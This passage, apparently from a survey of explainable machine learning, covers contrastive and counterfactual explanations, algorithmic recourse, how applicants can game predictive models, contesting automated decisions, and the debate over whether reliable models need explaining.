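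A fact that appears in no sufficient reason, such as the career gap, therefore appears in no contrastive explanation either. It also follows that if changing one fact alone would reverse the output, that fact belongs to every sufficient reason.

The theorem covers only the question "why this output and not any other?", but people often have one alternative in mind. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a model that suggests an outing for a friend. It suggests the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days if she likes climbing and on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema to a friend who likes reading. If she asks "why not the beach?", the only contrastive explanation is the temperature. But the temperature alone is not a sufficient reason for the cinema, since the model would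 have suggested the mountains to a skier on the same day.

Contrastive explanations are usually shorter than sufficient reasons. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues computed both for 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets. For models made of many decision trees, sufficient reasons contained nine features on average, while contrastive explanations contained two. For small neural networks, the averages were about 20 and two. People may therefore find an answer to "why not?" easier to understand than an answer to "why?", although one case can have many contrastive explanations.

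### From facts to new values

A contrastive explanation names the facts that would have to differ but not their new values. That suffices for a licence, which an applicant either has or lacks, but a borrower rejected because of her income also needs to know how much more would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation describes a specific altered case, close to the real one, for which the model gives the other output. For example, she would have got the loan with an income of $35,000 instead of $20,000.

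Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding such a case by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered case and y′ is the desired output. The first term is a penalty that is zero if the altered case gets exactly y′. The second term, d, is the distance between x and x′. The weight λ sets how much missing y′ counts relative to that distance. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

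Suppose a recruiter's model adds an applicant's test mark to four points for each year of experience, and one applicant is 10 points short. If the program changes only the mark and counts five marks as one unit of distance, it has to find the number of extra marks m that minimises

λ(10 − m)² + m/5.

| λ | Extra marks in the best solution | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
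| 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

When the weight λ is lowest, the penalty for a miss is so small that the best solution is to change nothing. As λ rises, the solution approaches the 10 marks that the applicant needs.

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to fit the data. The search uses the same techniques but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The person who receives the result doesn't have to know anything about the weights, of which there were 941 in even a small network that Wachter and colleagues trained.

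### How the distance measure determines the answer

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

For each feature k, the method divides the size of the change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people usually differ on that feature. The MAD is the median distance between each person's value and the median value in the dataset. A change of five marks therefore counts as small if marks vary a lot.

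Suppose the MAD in the recruiter's model is five marks for the test and one year for experience. The applicant still needs 10 points but can now change both facts.

| Distance measure | Nearest change that adds 10 points |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 2.5 more years of experience |
| Sum of the squared changes | 2.35 more years and 0.6 more marks |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its MAD | 10 more marks |

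The model is the same in every row. Without the MAD, one mark counts as much as one year, so gaining points through experience appears to take less change. Squaring favours small changes across several features, while the plain sums tend to concentrate the change in a few, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. Models trained on this dataset are known to be biased against black students. The researchers searched for the changes that would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the results for one black student with a low prediction.

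| | GPA | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Changes divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

A GPA of 5.3 is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The measure produced it because GPAs cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in GPA counted as small. All three measures changed the student's race, which is evidence that race affected the prediction. The final explanations for white students never changed race, although the same network had assessed those students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

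Distance can also affect the exact methods. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the duality theorem still holds if one considers only cases within a set distance of the real one, but the explanations can change with that distance. In one of their examples, two features both have the value 1, and the output changes if both fall to 0.5 or if either falls to 0. If no feature may change by more than 0.5, the only contrastive explanation contains both features. If they may change by up to 1, each feature alone is a contrastive explanation.

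Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have long debated how to measure closeness between possible worlds and have not reached agreement. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call it contentious even to assume that a sensible measure of similarity exists.

### Many true answers

A distance measure often leaves several equally close answers. If distance is the number of changed facts, the warehouse applicant has two equally close routes to an invitation. Ignatiev and colleagues counted such ties in their tree models, treating values that no tree distinguishes as the same. The median prediction had 19 equally close altered cases, and one had 17,697. They left the count unfinished for the 428 of 3,755 predictions where it took more than five minutes, so the true median may be higher.

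Whoever selects from these answers may have something to hide. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose model uses income, years worked and gender. The lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have told her about gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under a rule fixed in advance.

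Changing the applicant's gender alone would have reversed this lender's decision, so by the duality theorem every sufficient reason for her rejection includes gender. The lender could give a true why-not explanation without mentioning gender, but a correct why explanation would have to include it. This protection works only if changing the sensitive fact could reverse the decision by itself. It would not help the 60-year-old without a licence whose employer rejects everyone over 55, because she would have to be younger and also have a licence.

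A dishonest lender can also choose the ranking rule after seeing the candidate explanations. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, the model rejects a woman who earns €25,000, is 30 and has a temporary job. It would accept a man of the same age and job type who earns €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job who earns €26,000. A rule that counts changed facts ranks the man as closer to the applicant, because he differs from her in two facts and the other woman differs in three. A standard distance on rescaled values ranks the other woman as closer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the man. The lender can therefore publish the distance rule and avoid mentioning gender.

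Hinns and colleagues studied whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations. Even with full access to the procedure, the auditor often couldn't tell them from honest ones by closeness, realism or number of changes, because honest explanations vary so much on these measures. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. Running the search from different random starting points can produce them. This helps a person whose nearest counterfactual requires a change she can't make, but someone still decides which ones she sees.

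A complete list of contrastive explanations removes that choice. Ignatiev and colleagues produced complete lists for tree models trained on six datasets, taking 0.1 to 17 seconds per case on average. In a German credit dataset, each case had an average of 67 contrastive explanations. An auditor could use a program to search such a list for gender, but few applicants would want to read it.

### Impossible and trivial changes

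The law school example produced other impossible students. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as −0.3 and 0.9, and one student's counterfactual GPA was 8.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed the race values by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. In a later example about diabetes risk, they also kept every measurement within the range found in the data.

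Such limits work on one feature at a time and can miss impossible combinations. In the diabetes example, one woman's explanation changed her insulin level but not her blood glucose, although the body regulates the two together. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They reply that this suits a person checking her record for mistakes, since a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. They add that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. Their reply is weaker if she wants to know what lowering her insulin would do.

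The problem is clearer with images, where the same kind of search can make a model mislabel a picture with changes people barely notice. These altered pictures appear to fall just outside the set of realistic images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered case must be possible as well as close, and that being possible is at least as important. A common test of plausibility is how closely the altered case resembles real cases in the data.

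Plausibility rules can also hide information. A rule against changing a person's race makes sense in advice about a future application, but it would have removed the evidence of bias from the law school example. The right restrictions therefore depend on whether the person wants a better decision in future (recourse) or wants to contest the decision already made.

Even a realistic change may seem trivial. Suppose a patient's sepsis score is 36 and the threshold is 35. A slightly lower pulse might have prevented the alert, but the doctor would learn from this only how close the score was to the threshold. The doctor probably cares more about a badly abnormal lactate result, even though it would have had to change much more to prevent the alert.

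A trivial fact can still be useful to a developer. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real image of a 6, they found that changing a single pixel at the edge reversed the result. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to rely on them. This doesn't explain what makes a 6 look real, but it reveals a weakness in the model.

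### Guarantees beyond one altered case

An ordinary counterfactual describes one altered case and doesn't guarantee the same outcome in similar ones. The applicant who needed 10 more marks might get them two years later, when other facts on her form have also changed and the extra marks may no longer be enough. Two papers from 2026 examine what stronger guarantees explanations can provide.

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that people might want from a why-not explanation and prove that some combinations are impossible. No method can always give an answer, name only facts of the real case, and ensure that any change to those facts would change the output. For example, the friend who got the cinema would still have got it if the day had been mild, or if she had liked climbing. Some changes to both facts would also have left the result the same. A method must therefore give her no answer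 or drop one of the other two requirements, for example by naming a value that isn't in her case, such as "hot".

The compatible combinations give five types of explanation, but nearly all existing methods produce only one. That type gives new values that would change the output if the rest of the case stayed the same. Another type identifies facts that every case with a certain output must have. In the warehouse example, nobody gets an invitation without a licence, and the employer could say so before anyone applies.

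Ignatiev and colleagues add a guarantee by stating which facts must stay as they are. To see how their method works, suppose another warehouse applicant has experience but neither a licence nor a test.

1. Find a contrastive explanation and an altered case that proves it. Here the explanation is {licence}, and the altered case is the same applicant with a licence.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the new output that includes the changed facts. A licence and experience together guarantee an invitation.
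3. List the facts in that reason that did not change. Here the only one is experience.

The explanation is that the applicant would get an invitation if he had a licence and kept his experience, regardless of the test and the career gap. He learns from this which fact to change, which to keep and which to ignore. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the second step is always possible. In the worst case, the person must keep every other fact the same, and the guarantee then covers only one altered case.

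The method was compared with three others, each of which returns a single altered case. DiCE can generate several different counterfactuals, and Growing Spheres searches progressively further from the real case. The figures show the average number of features changed.

| Method | Tree models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| With the added guarantee | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
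| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 20.1 |

The last row is surprising because Wachter and colleagues chose their distance partly to keep the number of changes small. But the experiment scaled the features differently, and the method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. Ignatiev and colleagues say the results are not a general ranking.

How much a person can ignore under the guarantee depends on the model. In the tree models, an average of 58 per cent of the features were free to take any value. In the neural networks, only 17 per cent were, and about a fifth of the explanations covered a single altered case. Choosing a better altered case in the first step raised the share of free features to 22 per cent and reduced the share of single-case explanations to 12 per cent.

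## What-if explanations, recourse and contesting a decision

In a what-if query, the decision subject chooses the change herself, whereas in a counterfactual explanation a program chooses it for her. She describes an altered case x′, and the system runs the model on it and returns the new output f(x′). Nobody has to define closeness between cases. If the system runs the same model that made the decision, the answer is exactly right for x′, but it doesn't cover any other case.

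If the rejected warehouse applicant asks about a licence, experience and the skills test one at a time, the answer is "rejected" each time. She gets "invited" only when she combines changes, such as a licence and the test. If she stops after three queries, she may conclude that nothing would help, because testing one fact at a time can't reveal that two facts work together. The four yes-or-no facts on her form allow 15 altered versions, and 20 such facts would allow more than a million. A counterfactual search explores these combinations for her.

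### Changing an input and acting in the world

Suppose now that a forklift licence takes three years of supervised driving, and that those years count as experience. The query that changes only the licence then describes someone with a licence and no experience, and no such person exists. The model still correctly returns "rejected" for that form. But if the applicant earned a licence, she would also gain experience and be invited, so she would be wrong to treat the query as a forecast.

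*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) makes this the basis of a causal account of recourse, the steps a decision subject can take to get a better decision in future. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one fact in terms of its causes and of background influences outside the data. An action replaces the equation for the fact the person changes, and the remaining equations give the consequences.

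In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, a total of $200,000. If she may change only one input, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in the example save 30 per cent of their salary, so

savings = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects her savings. The causal method finds the effect of a raise in three steps.

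1. Work out U from her present situation. It is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Make the change, here by setting her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate what follows. Her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and another $1.50 through savings.

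To give advice, a program searches for the cheapest action A that satisfies

f(x_A) ≠ f(x),

where x_A is the person's case after the action and all its effects. Karimi and colleagues proved that the resulting action never costs more than one that somebody reads straight off a counterfactual explanation. They also proved that the counterfactual is a safe guide in general only if the facts the person changes have no effect on the others. Side effects can work against her too. A farming team might move its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual included a higher altitude, only to find that the colder air there cancelled the benefit.

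Counterfactual and causal recommendations can differ greatly. On a German credit dataset, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man amounted to waiting six years. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. Across 50 people whom the models had rated as bad risks, the counterfactual advice required changes that were on average 39 per cent larger than the causal advice did with a logistic regression, and 65 per cent larger with a decision tree. These percentages would be wrong if it were wrong to measure each change relative to the feature's range, or if the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues estimated by fitting a regression to the data, were wrong.

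The causal view also changes which facts an adviser may leave out. People can't change their race or directly set their credit score, but the score may rise if they save more, so a tool that treats it as fixed will miss useful advice. Some actions also add to a natural process without replacing it. A diabetic who injects insulin doesn't switch off her body's own regulation, so the effect on her health may differ from what the model predicts when someone enters a new insulin value.

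All this requires knowledge that institutions rarely have. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a full causal model is often unavailable and reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without one. A program that has only a diagram of which facts affect which can still find actions that will probably work.

### Why people want recourse

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) starts from the fact that people make long plans in which each step is a means to the next. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. Being refused the loan upsets the entire plan. The paper cites a New Jersey study in which 42 per cent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45 per cent of those could not find another.

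Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that a person needs to know in advance that she would have some way to put right a decision that went against her, and that getting one decision reversed isn't enough. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they compare this with friendship, since a friend favours you today and would still do so if circumstances changed. For readers who prefer Kantian ethics, they add an argument from dignity, which they tie to the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

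Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) uses the capability approach instead. As Huang and Grote summarise it, this approach separates what people achieve, such as having a job or good health, from the real options open to them. On this view, recourse is valuable because it gives people options. Advice to spend three years in training may be correct, but an applicant with two small children may have no real option to follow it. The capability approach therefore favours giving several recommendations that differ in time and cost.

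Both arguments support recourse only if following the advice leads to the promised result.

### How the advice fails

Advice on how to reverse a decision can become outdated while a person is following it. Suppose a borrower's monthly income is $100 below what a bank requires and falls by $20 each year because her employer is cutting hours. If she needs three years to add $100, she will still be $60 short. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) prove in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that adding a safety margin doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually use it up. Recalculating the advice after three years doesn't solve it either, because the new action will also take time.

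De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting how a person's circumstances will have changed by the time she finishes acting, and choosing an action that works across those forecasts. In their simulations, existing methods, even those designed to be robust, failed more often as the trend over time got stronger. The accuracy of the forecasts limits how well their own method can work.

The institution may also replace the model, which can invalidate earlier advice. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) calls this an "unfortunate counterfactual event". Even if the model stays the same, advice can fail when people compete for limited places. Suppose an employer interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores and tells 20 rejected people that ten more marks would have put them in the top ten. If all 20 gain those marks, at least ten will be rejected again. *Setting the Right Expectations*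 found advice unreliable in several simulations of this kind of competition, and *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) criticises most earlier research for treating each person's recourse separately.

Advice to rejected applicants can itself cause the model to change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The degree makes someone a better engineer, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good engineer and can be faked with free tools. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will use such tools and the activity will stop predicting skill. The next version of the model will then give it no weight, and applicants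 who followed the advice will still face rejection.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming in causal terms. An action is an improvement if it raises the quality that the model is supposed to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that recommending gaming means recommending "fooling the predictor". They require that recommended actions be likely to make the person qualified, instead of requiring that they get the model to accept her.

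The method of Karimi and colleagues does not meet this condition, because it looks for the easiest route to acceptance and can recommend gaming. König, Fokkema and colleagues tested it on college admissions data, along with ordinary counterfactuals and the improvement-focused method. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. Acceptance among those people then fell by nearly 80 per cent under both Karimi's method and ordinary counterfactuals, but did not change under the improvement-focused method. The researchers had deliberately made gaming easier than improving, so the size of the fall does not predict what would happen at real colleges. But the test shows that a correct causal model does not prevent such a fall if the advice is designed only to change the predictive model's output.

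Advice to improve can also fail, though this seems to happen less often. In another of their examples, the model accepts all applicants with a degree, 55 per cent of whom are qualified, and rejects those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The rejected applicants tend to be less able to work independently, which the data don't record, and only about 18 per cent of them would be qualified even with a degree. If they all get one and make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share among degree holders drops to about 43 per cent. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed advice.

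Institutions could plan for such reactions. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a lender that scores people with a weighted sum and advises them how to raise their scores. People put most effort into easy changes that raise the score a lot, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. When the lender retrains, its advice changes and applicants have to adjust again. Avasarala and colleagues propose a stable model, one that the lender would get again if it retrained on the data resulting from its own advice. They proved that repeated retraining approaches such a model if people respond weakly enough to the advice. A lender using this method would need to know the causal links between the features and how difficult each change is for people.

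A simpler remedy would be for the institution to promise that its advice stays valid for a fixed period, so that the applicant could ignore later versions of the model. The institution would bear the risk of accepting people who had gamed the model, which would give it a good reason to recommend only real improvements.

### Contesting a past decision

Recourse requires the person to change, on the assumption that the original decision was acceptable. If the decision was wrong, she should not have to change. Contestability means that she has enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. Huang and Grote also include demands for a review, a correction or a new run of the procedure, and they distinguish contestability from two other purposes of explanation.

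| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Use of the model for everyone | A future decision about one person | A past decision about one person |
| Relationship | The public relies on experts | Cooperative | Adversarial |
| Who has to act | Developers and institutions show that the model is reliable and fair | The decision subject changes her situation | The decision subject finds the error |

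Huang and Grote ask only that an applicant have enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A stricter standard would be hard to defend, since the institution holds most of the evidence. They also assume that no person takes part in the decision. If a recruiter makes the final decision, an applicant who learns how the model's output would have changed still doesn't know what the recruiter would have done.

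Under these assumptions, a single counterfactual explanation helps with some errors more than others, and it can be powerful evidence of discrimination. In an example from Huang and Grote, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. A search for the smallest change might return only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that he may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because the employer had no right to consider race. A counterfactual can therefore support a complaint even if advice for the future would leave it out.

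An institution that wanted to rule out discrimination would also have to check combinations of attributes such as race and sex. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing every possible change takes three checks for two yes-or-no attributes and 31 for five.

A person contesting a decision may need other evidence besides the right counterfactual. Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skilled jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit, would have needed to know that a better personality test result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the result and had little relevance to the work.

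A model can also be accurate overall and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The explanation he receives is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument that the model is wrong about him, if he knows enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition to recognise it.

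Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. The bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record overstates her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that a debt-to-income ratio below some figure would have been enough, and she knew that hers was already lower, she would discover the mistake. But the bank might equally tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would learn nothing about the mistake. Wachter and colleagues defended their method partly on the grounds that it helps people check their records. Huang and Grote's more practical answer is that the bank should show Aisha the record and ask whether it is right.

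### A limited number of queries

Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects choose changes to their own data and test them on the model, up to a fixed number. Kenji could test a change of race directly, so the employer could no longer choose which true explanation he hears. People could also draw on what they know about themselves, such as a diagnosis that no general procedure would vary.

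The 60-year-old without a licence applied to an employer that rejects everyone over 55 and everyone without a licence. She could ask what would happen if she had a licence, and then what would happen if she had a licence and were 50. The answers would be "rejected" and "invited", which reveals the age rule because only her age differs between the two queries. The employer could still reply that it would have rejected her at any age because she has no licence, so the result is better suited to starting a review than to winning one.

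Queries are limited because the answers reveal information about the model and perhaps about the people in its training data. The recruiter's model from the earlier example adds an applicant's test mark to four points for each year of experience. If the system returned exact scores, an applicant could work out both weights from one query with an extra mark and another with an extra year. In general, n + 1 exact scores are enough to work out a weighted sum of n features. Returning only "invited" or "rejected" reveals much less per query, but applicants can pool their results, so a limit for each person doesn't fully protect the formula.

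If the limit on queries is low, applicants have to choose them carefully. With three queries, the warehouse applicant who tests one fact at a time gets three rejections and has no query left to test the combination that works. Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible suspicions first, or spreading the queries over different kinds of facts, but they admit that neither guarantees success. Many people won't know which facts about themselves matter. Behm, for example, knew about his disorder but may not have connected it with the test.

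Huang and Grote therefore want institutions to publish short documents on how the model works and to provide case workers who know the law, the field and the model. A case worker could suggest that Behm query his test result, much as a doctor raises questions a patient wouldn't have thought of. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. Better knowledge of the model also makes it easier to game, especially for people who already have advantages.

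The proposal seems most useful to someone who already suspects a particular kind of unfairness. Showing people their records is a simpler way to catch clerical errors. An auditor with full access can search systematically for discrimination that affects many people, without relying on each victim to ask the right question. The institution must also keep the version of the model that made the decision, because the queries have to run on that version. A person who wants recourse instead needs answers from the version that will be in use when she next applies.

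Queries are also limited to facts that the model takes as inputs. If the hospital's form has no field for thalassaemia, Yaojun can't test its effect and has to tell someone who is allowed to override the output. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) call this freedom to go beyond the formal criteria "negotiability" in *A cold, technical decision-maker*. They held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, using scenarios such as credit scoring and job screening. Participants thought that AI applied rigid criteria well but was largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. The scenarios were hypothetical and the groups small, so the workshops can't show how common this view is.

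## Trustworthiness and whether a reliable model needs explaining

Why, why-not and what-if explanations all describe how a model uses the facts of a case. Some philosophers hold that a decision-maker doesn't need these explanations if the model is right often enough. In their view, a good record justifies trusting a system, and only the people who build and repair it need to know how it works inside.

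### The argument from reliability

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A decision procedure should lead to the right outcome as often as possible.
2. Testing can show how often a model is right, even if nobody understands how it works.
3. A requirement that models be explainable makes them less accurate.
4. Institutions should therefore use the most reliable model, even if it is opaque.

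Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, connects the first step with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. Lawyers, impartial judges and rules of evidence make it likely that a criminal court will convict the guilty and release the innocent. A verdict reached by following this procedure is justified even if it turns out to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital could justify a diagnosis by showing that it consistently used a model with a good record.

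In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London made the best-known medical case that careful testing matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

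In 2020, Maya Krishnan answered three arguments for demanding explanations, which Buijsman summarises. The first is that decision-makers need explanations before they can justifiably believe a model's output. Krishnan replied that a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process, a position philosophers call reliabilism. The second is that explanations expose discrimination. She replied that researchers can find and correct discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is that a doctor who disagrees with a model needs an explanation to reconcile the two opinions. Krishnan thought it enough to know which features the model considered.

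Her answer about discrimination works better for groups than for individuals. A comparison of outcomes can show that a hiring screen rejects far more women than men, but not whether sex decided a particular woman's case. Her answer about disagreement seems weaker. If a doctor sees no sign of sepsis but the model gives a high score, a list showing that the model used lactate, pulse and age doesn't show whether the doctor should trust the score or her own judgement.

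### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply reliabilism to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They hold that people are justified in believing a model's results if the model is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable system recommended it.

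Durán's 2024 definition of reliability, which Buijsman quotes, requires people to specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators". These come from formal methods, performance measures, expert competence and research practice. A model that tests well can therefore still count as unreliable if it conflicts with expert knowledge. For example, a system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces might make few errors on its test data, but it would not count as reliable, because experts don't accept facial structure as a sign of criminality.

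Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can remove opacity. Suppose a hospital can't follow how model A works and adds a program P to display it. P may ignore important variables, so the doctor needs a reason to believe P, and the problem has only moved from A to P. This is a fair warning about post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to an interpretable model, which needs no second program. The argument also fits poorly with reliabilism, because if testing can justify trust in an opaque model, it should also justify trust in an opaque explainer, provided someone has tested how faithful its explanations are.

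Durán and Jongsma's conclusion is more modest than London's. They argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an output but isn't enough to justify acting on it. For example, a reliable prediction that an operation would prolong a patient's life doesn't settle whether she should have it, since she may not want it. In *Response to our reviewers*, they list a similar worry as common among commentators, that computational reliabilism is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

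### What testing can establish

The second step of the argument assumes that good tests are available. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, regard computational reliabilism as essential good practice. Under this approach, developers test a model on new data, compare it with competitors and earlier versions, and consult experts throughout the design. But Theunissen and Browning object that most of this happens in the laboratory. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90 per cent accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system often couldn't read them. It became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

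Theunissen and Browning want institutions to explain how they designed and tested a system, how clinicians contributed, and how staff will keep it accurate over time. They call this an institutional explanation. A doctor who knows that a skin cancer model was trained mainly on data from light-skinned patients has a reason to doubt it for a dark-skinned patient, even if she doesn't know how it works internally. Such an explanation helps her decide when to rely on the model, though it doesn't show why the model gave a particular output.

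Testing also requires something to compare the output with. This is a problem in black hole imaging, where researchers reconstruct images from sparse radio data that many different images would fit. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) conclude in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without explaining it, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks.

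In high-stakes decisions, institutions can't always check a model's predictions against what happened. A hospital can compare a sepsis alert with later laboratory results and the course of the illness. But an employer that never hires the applicants its model rejects can't find out how many of them would have done the job well, and a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have come to his hearing. The employer and the court may have good evidence about the people they hired or released, but very little about those they rejected or detained.

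Even a correct figure for average accuracy can hide errors about unusual people. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassaemia, might be one of 20 such patients in a test of 10,000. The model could be wrong about all 20 and right about 9,500 of the rest, for an accuracy of 95 per cent. Getting all 20 right would raise its accuracy only to 95.2 per cent.

An accurate model can also be dangerous to follow. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but the records showed fewer deaths among these patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Tests on similar records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping these patients alive. A defender of the argument from reliability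 can reply that the model predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the mistake would lie in how the hospital used it. But nobody could have seen the danger without learning how the model treated asthma.

### Accurate models and accurate decisions

The third step, that explainability costs accuracy, is also disputed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, and Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear inverse relation between the two. If an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one, the argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

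Buijsman's main reply accepts that outcomes are what matter, but points out that a person usually makes the final decision, so its accuracy can differ from the model's. A hypothetical case shows how large the difference can be. A doctor would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right without help. An opaque model gets 90 right and an interpretable one gets 86, but the doctor makes the final decision with either model.

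The number of right decisions is

a + pm + qd,

where a is the number of cases that both get right, m the number that only the model gets right, and d the number that only the doctor gets right. The doctor follows the model in a share p of the m cases and keeps her own diagnosis in a share q of the d cases. Suppose that a, m and d are 74, 16 and 6 with the opaque model, and 72, 14 and 8 with the interpretable one.

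| What the doctor does when she and the model disagree | Right decisions with the opaque model | Right decisions with the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own diagnosis | 80 | 80 |
| Follows the model half the time, whether or not it is right | 85 | 83 |
| Picks the right side three quarters of the time | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Always follows the model | 90 | 86 |

The opaque model does at least as well in every row, but the doctor may not behave the same way with both. If she can only guess whether to trust the opaque model, but picks the right side three quarters of the time with the interpretable one, the interpretable model leads to 88.5 right decisions and the opaque one to 85, even though the opaque model is more accurate. The result depends on whether explanations help her tell good advice from bad. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation tools have made little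 difference in experiments, which he thinks is because they don't give people real understanding. That may be true, but his claim about better explanations then rests on only a few studies.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends interpretable systems on similar grounds. Some clinicians want a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine, and knowing why it marked an area may matter more to them than a small gain in accuracy. Experts are also prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially when the system seems opaque to them. If doctors ignore an accurate model for this reason, the hospital doesn't benefit from its accuracy.

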